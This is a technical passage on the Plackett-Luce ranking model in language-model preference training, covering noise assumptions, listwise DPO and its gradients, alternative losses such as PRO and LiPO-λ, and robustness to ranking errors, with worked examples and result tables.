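The first factor is the probability that y₂ beats y₃, and the second is the probability that both scores are below s. Because the joint probability is the product of the two, the order of y₂ and y₃ is independent of whether both score below s. Multiplying by the density of u₁ at s and integrating over s gives e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) times the first factor, which is the Plackett-Luce probability. Repeating this step extends the result to lists of any length.

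A ranking depends only on the order of the noisy scores, so any increasing transformation of them leaves the model unchanged. A decreasing transformation reverses the order, so the ranking can also be described as a race in which the highest score has the shortest finishing time. If a response's score u is its reward r plus standard Gumbel noise, the finishing time e^(−u) has an exponential distribution with rate e^r. While both are unfinished, a response with a reward of 1 is therefore e times as likely to finish next as a response with a reward of 0.

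Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the same likelihood appears in the Cox model, which statisticians use for survival times. The Cox model lets all the rates rise or fall together during the race but keeps the ratio between any two constant, so one response is ahead of another across the whole distribution of outcomes. A response that some readers love and others hate would break this condition because it would be more likely to finish both very early and very late. Nagpal concludes that the model will probably misestimate preferences on polarising subjects. The argument is theoretical, but the divisive poem discussed earlier is an example of the problem.

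### What lists reveal about the noise

Errors need not be Gumbel to give Bradley-Terry win rates. If we reverse the Gumbel distribution, so that its longer tail is on the low side, the difference between two errors is still logistic, and every pair of responses keeps the same win rate. However, the probabilities of full rankings change. Reversed Gumbel noise is equivalent to building the ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly picking the worst remaining response with probability proportional to e^(−r). With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best response comes first 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% under ordinary Gumbel noise.

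Luce's axiom requires the odds of choosing one response over another to stay the same whatever else is in the list. Yellott proved in 1977 that if the errors are independent and follow one distribution, and choices from lists of three or more responses always satisfy the axiom, then that distribution must be Gumbel, though its location and scale can vary.

Gaussian noise, as in Thurstone's model, violates the axiom and gives no simple formula for the probability of a ranking. The probability that K noisy scores fall in a given order is an integral over K − 1 dimensions, which usually requires numerical approximation. The Gaussian and logistic curves are nearly identical for pairs, but the predictions of the corresponding models differ more as lists get longer. The table shows how often a response comes first if it beats each of its equally good competitors 80% of the time.

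| Responses in the list | Gumbel noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 31% | 40% |

With ten responses, about 100 choices would make the difference twice the standard error, if the 80% is known exactly. The earlier comparison of three linked pairs needed about 2,800 judgements. Lists therefore make it much easier to test the shape of the noise, although a Gumbel model could still fail the test because the errors are correlated or some responses are noisier than others.

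### Near-duplicate responses

The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom, also called independence from irrelevant alternatives, uses near-duplicate responses. Suppose two equally good answers, A and B, are each ranked first half the time. We then add B′, a copy of B with one comma moved. Readers who preferred A should still rank it first, and readers who preferred B should split randomly between B and B′, giving first-choice shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. If the three responses have equal rewards, the Plackett-Luce model instead predicts a third for each.

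How training on such data distorts the rewards depends on the loss. In this example, A comes either first or last, and each of the four possible rankings occurs 25% of the time. A logistic fit to all the pairs correctly estimates that A beats B 50% of the time. A fit to the first choices alone gives 67%, because B and B′ split their supporters. A fit with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood gives 44%, because A loses two successive choices when it is last but wins only one when it is first.

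Samples from one policy can easily be this similar, particularly when the policy is confident. Removing near-duplicates before ranking reduces the problem. A developer can also test the axiom by collecting first choices with and without B′ and checking whether the odds of A against B change. A model with correlated errors on B and B′ would describe the readers better, but it would not have the simple formula.

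Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is sometimes too strong for real applications, but some methods depend on it explicitly. In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) train language-model agents on the best attempts in small batches, and they assume independence so that the rankings in different batches agree with one overall order.

### Listwise DPO and its gradient

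To train a policy directly on rankings, replace each reward with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), as in DPO. The term β log Z(x) multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels at each choice. Write s_k = β log[π(y_k|x)/π_ref(y_k|x)] for the score of the response in place k. The loss for one ranking is

L_PL = −Σ log[ e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K)) ], summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

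For K = 2 this is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), the ordinary DPO loss.

Let q_kj be the probability, according to the current policy's scores, that the annotator would pick y_j at choice k. The gradient is then

∇L_PL = −β Σ_k Σ_(j>k) q_kj [∇log π(y_k|x) − ∇log π(y_j|x)].

Each choice raises the probability of the response the annotator picked and lowers that of the alternatives still in the list. An alternative has more weight if the policy's scores made it a likely pick. With two responses, the weight q₁₂ is σ(−βρ), the same as in DPO.

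At the start of training, all the scores are zero, so every remaining response is equally likely to be picked. With three responses, each alternative at the first choice has a weight of 1/3, and the only alternative at the second choice has a weight of 1/2. The table shows the total push on each log-probability, in units of β, for this loss and two others.

| Response | Plackett-Luce | DPO on all three pairs | First choice only |
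|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | +0.67 | +1 | +0.67 |
| Ranked second | +0.17 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Ranked third | −0.83 | −1 | −0.33 |

The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the worst response down harder than it pushes the best one up, and the imbalance grows with the length of the list. With eight responses, the initial push is −1.72 on the worst and +0.88 on the best. DPO on all the pairs is initially symmetric because the best response wins as many pairs as the worst one loses.

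### Why the pairs in a list are not independent

A developer can avoid a listwise loss by splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of eight responses yields 28.

If the Plackett-Luce model holds, each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the logistic loss for each pair is correct on its own. But the sum of the losses over all 28 pairs is not the negative log-likelihood of the list, because it treats the pairs as independent. A ranking that puts y₁ above y₂ and y₂ above y₃ must also put y₁ above y₃. If the three pairs were judged independently, responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would form a cycle 12.7% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

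Pairs from the same ranking also share errors. An annotator who overlooks a mistake in one answer may rank that answer above several better ones, which produces several wrong labels. A developer should also keep all the pairs from a prompt together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the model remembers a list it has seen.

The table gives the number of separately judged pairs, drawn at random from the list, needed to estimate the reward differences as precisely as one ranking of the list. The calculation assumes that the responses are equally good and the noise is Gumbel.

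| Responses | Pairs in the list | First choice only | All pairs, logistic loss | Plackett-Luce likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.75 | 9.33 | 10.56 |

The 28 pairs from a list of eight carry about as much information as nine independent judgements. A developer who treats all 28 as independent would calculate standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.7. The calculation supports Ma and colleagues' remark that pairwise methods are less statistically efficient, but the loss is modest. With lists of eight, all-pairs training needs 13% more lists than the Plackett-Luce likelihood to reach the same precision. A full ranking of eight provides about ten times as much information per prompt as one random pair.

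It is less clear how much labelling effort ranking saves. One annotator can rank eight responses after reading the prompt once, whereas ten annotators judging one pair each would read the prompt ten times and 20 responses in total. But sorting eight responses can take 16 comparisons even with an efficient procedure, and a tired annotator may order the middle of the list carelessly.

### Likelihoods and ranking losses

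When only the best response is known, the likelihood is just the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. The loss is the negative log of the best response's softmax probability, which is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements. Each prompt has one response that meets all the requirements and several unranked responses that do not. The loss suits such data because it does not require a ranking of the losing responses. The researchers generated those responses from altered instructions, so it would be hard to justify calling the loss a model of annotators' errors.

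Some datasets record ratings instead of a full order, which leaves groups of tied responses. The Plackett-Luce model never produces ties, but one can treat the order within each group as unknown and add up the probabilities of all the orders that are consistent with the ratings. A group of 20 responses has more than 10¹⁸ orders. Ma and colleagues replace the sum with a one-dimensional integral. If A is the higher group and B the lower one, the probability that everything in A ranks above everything in B is

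∫ ∏ (1 − u^(w_a)) du, from u = 0 to 1,

where the product covers the responses in A, and w_a is e^(r_a) divided by the sum of e^r over B. With two equally good responses in each group, each w_a is 1/2 and the integral is 1/6, as it should be, since there are six ways to choose the top two of four. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the group's size instead of its factorial. Unlike TODO, this method does not take a tie as evidence that two responses are close in quality.

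*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces preference ranking optimization (PRO), which applies the Plackett-Luce formula to each response's average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. PRO also adds a supervised loss on the best response. It matches listwise DPO only in the ranking formula, although *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as equivalent. The ranking part of PRO's loss is a likelihood if annotators' rewards are average log-probabilities, but the complete loss is not a likelihood.

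Song and colleagues also propose a version that uses a reward model to vary the penalties. At each choice, it multiplies each alternative's score by the gap in estimated reward between that alternative and the chosen response. It multiplies the chosen response's score by the largest of these gaps. This strengthens the penalty on clearly worse responses. But adding the same constant to every score changes this loss, which cannot happen with a Plackett-Luce likelihood.

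The listwise softmax loss, which comes from the search-ranking method ListNet, uses a numerical label for each response. It divides each label by the sum of the labels and trains the softmax of the scores to match these shares. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *COS-DPO* that it reduces to DPO for two responses labeled 1 and 0. For longer lists, the loss corresponds to a likelihood if the labels are counts of how often each response came first.

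Liu and colleagues test this loss with a different kind of label, the average probability that a response beats the others in its list. Suppose the rewards are again 2, 1 and 0. If we count each response's comparison with itself as half a win, the average win rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 47%, 33% and 20%, compared with true first-choice probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The softmax loss would therefore fit reward gaps of 0.34 and 0.52, when both true gaps are 1.

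Liu and colleagues prefer a loss that weights pairs, called LiPO-λ. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

|G_i − G_j| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|,

where G = 2^ψ − 1, ψ is the response's label between 0 and 1, and τ is its current place when the policy's scores determine the order. The weight is the amount by which swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain, a measure of ranking quality that emphasises the top of the list.

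For example, suppose the labels are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the policy already ranks the responses correctly. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are 0.40 for the first response against the third, 0.17 for the first against the second, and 0.04 for the second against the third. The weights also reflect how far apart the labels are. Liu and colleagues compare a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce likelihood treats them identically, whereas LiPO-λ gives the pair of first and third responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

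| Loss | What it uses | Is it a Plackett-Luce likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | The full order | Yes |
| First-choice softmax | The best response | Yes, for the first choice |
| PRO | The full order and the text of the best response | Only the ranking part, with its own score |
| DPO on all pairs | The order within each pair | No, though each pair has the right probability |
| Listwise softmax | A numerical label for each response | Only if the labels are first-choice frequencies |
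| LiPO-λ | Numerical labels and the policy's current order | No |

LiPO-λ is designed to improve a measure of ranking quality, so its scores have no direct interpretation as choice probabilities.

### Longer lists or better losses

Liu and colleagues compared these losses on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of HH. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare every pair. The pairwise losses used all the pairs, so they covered the same responses as the listwise losses. Pairwise DPO, listwise DPO and LiPO-λ all improved when there were more than two responses per prompt. LiPO-λ improved with each increase in list length and did better than both versions of DPO. Liu and colleagues describe the list likelihood behind PRO as ineffective.

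The improvement in pairwise DPO shows that longer lists can help without a listwise loss. LiPO-λ's lead has at least two possible explanations: it emphasises the top of the list, and it uses the size of the differences between labels, while the two versions of DPO use only the order. Testing an all-pairs loss weighted only by label differences would separate these effects.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH, first with its original pairs and then with a third response added from either Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or ChatGPT. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training.

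| Training responses | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Original two | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Original two and one from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Original two and one from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO led by 2.6 points with two responses. A ranking of two responses is just a pair, so the Plackett-Luce likelihood has no advantage there and the lead must come from something else, such as the length-adjusted score, the missing reference policy or the supervised term. With three responses, PRO was slightly behind DPO in one case and 3.9 points ahead in the other, although the lists were equally long.

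The source of the third response mattered more than the choice of loss. Replacing Alpaca's response with ChatGPT's raised DPO's score by 4.8 points and PRO's by 9.3. PRO may have gained more because its supervised term trains the policy to imitate the best response, which would often be ChatGPT's. Song and colleagues set the weight of that term to 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.2 for lists of three, so their comparison of list lengths also varies the strength of imitation.

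Hong and colleagues tested the first-choice loss with one losing response per prompt and with three. They report the share of prompts in IFEval and IFBench, two tests of instruction following, for which the model met every requirement. These results come from the preference-training stage alone.

| Base model | Losing responses | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 76.3% | 34.0% |
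| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 79.4% | 38.4% |
| Tulu3-8B | 1 | 76.5% | 31.6% |
| Tulu3-8B | 3 | 80.1% | 35.0% |

The gains of 3 to 4 points are consistent across models and tests, though each figure comes from a single run. One of the three losing responses came from an instruction with half of its subjective requirements removed, another from one with all of them removed, and the third from one with their meaning reversed. Training on all three shows the model more kinds of failure. Testing the effect of the Plackett-Luce likelihood itself would require training ordinary DPO on the same three losing responses, each paired with the winner.

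These experiments are stronger evidence for collecting more responses per prompt than for using the Plackett-Luce likelihood. In the statistical calculation above, the likelihood's advantage over all-pairs training is also small, at most 13% for lists of up to eight equally good responses. A larger improvement in an experiment probably has another cause, such as better responses, more informative labels or an added supervised term.

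### Errors in the ranking

A longer list gives the annotator more opportunities to make a mistake, and a mistake about the top response can be especially harmful. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against the possibility that the recorded ranking is wrong. Let η be a number between 0 and 1, which they write as ρ. An imagined opponent may move a share η of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other rankings, and training minimises the loss in the worst case. The result is

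L_robust = (1 − η) L_PL(recorded ranking) + η L_PL(worst ranking).

Finding the worst ranking seems expensive, since eight responses have 40,320 orders. But it is always the one that lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. To see why, take two neighbours with scores a and b, and let R be the sum of the exponentiated scores below them. If a comes first, their contribution to the probability is

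[e^a/(e^a + e^b + R)] × [e^b/(e^b + R)].

Swapping them changes only the last denominator, to e^a + R. The ranking is therefore less probable when the lower score comes first, because the higher one stays in the denominator. Repeating such swaps leads to ascending order, so sorting the scores this way gives the least probable ranking.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a recorded ranking of 1, 2, 3, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the worst-case loss is 3.72. With η = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. The extra term grows as the scores move apart, so it discourages the policy from separating the responses too widely.

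For two responses, this method's loss depends on whether the policy's scores agree with the label. If they agree, the worst case is the opposite label, and the loss is that of conservative DPO with a flip rate of η. If they disagree, the recorded label is already the worst case, and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. The method therefore limits overconfidence but, unlike the mixture likelihood, does not reduce the weight of labels that are likely to be wrong.

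Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted training rankings either by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) on clean test rankings. The robust results use η = 0.05.

| Model | Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
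|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wrong response on top of every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B | Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong response on top of every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

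On clean rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss was better than DPO for the larger model and slightly worse for the smaller one. The DPO baseline trained on chosen and rejected responses instead of complete rankings, so the larger model's gain may come from the extra responses.

The listwise losses held up better when every list had the wrong response on top, because the rest of the list still contains correct information. Moving the third of four responses to the top reverses only two of the six pairs. The robust version did even better, but only with a well-chosen η. At η = 0.1, it scored 0.116 and 0.076 in this test, below the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss. When only 40% of the lists had a wrong top response, the robust version with η = 0.05 scored only 0.008 higher than the ordinary one for both models.

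In another test, Wu and colleagues had the policy generate new responses during training and a fixed reward model rank them. They compared lists of two and four responses, and GPT-4 judged the trained policy's answers against the dataset's preferred answers. The robust rows show results at the η with the highest GPT-4 win rate for each model, which was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger.

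| Responses per prompt | Loss | Qwen3-0.6B win rate | Qwen3-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 2 | Robust | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4 | Robust | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Without the robust term, increasing the number of responses from two to four slightly lowered the win rate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has to make finer distinctions in a longer list and makes more errors. With the robust term, lists of four beat pairs by 0.3 and 1.2 points. Most of the improvement was present with two responses, where the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models are the same.
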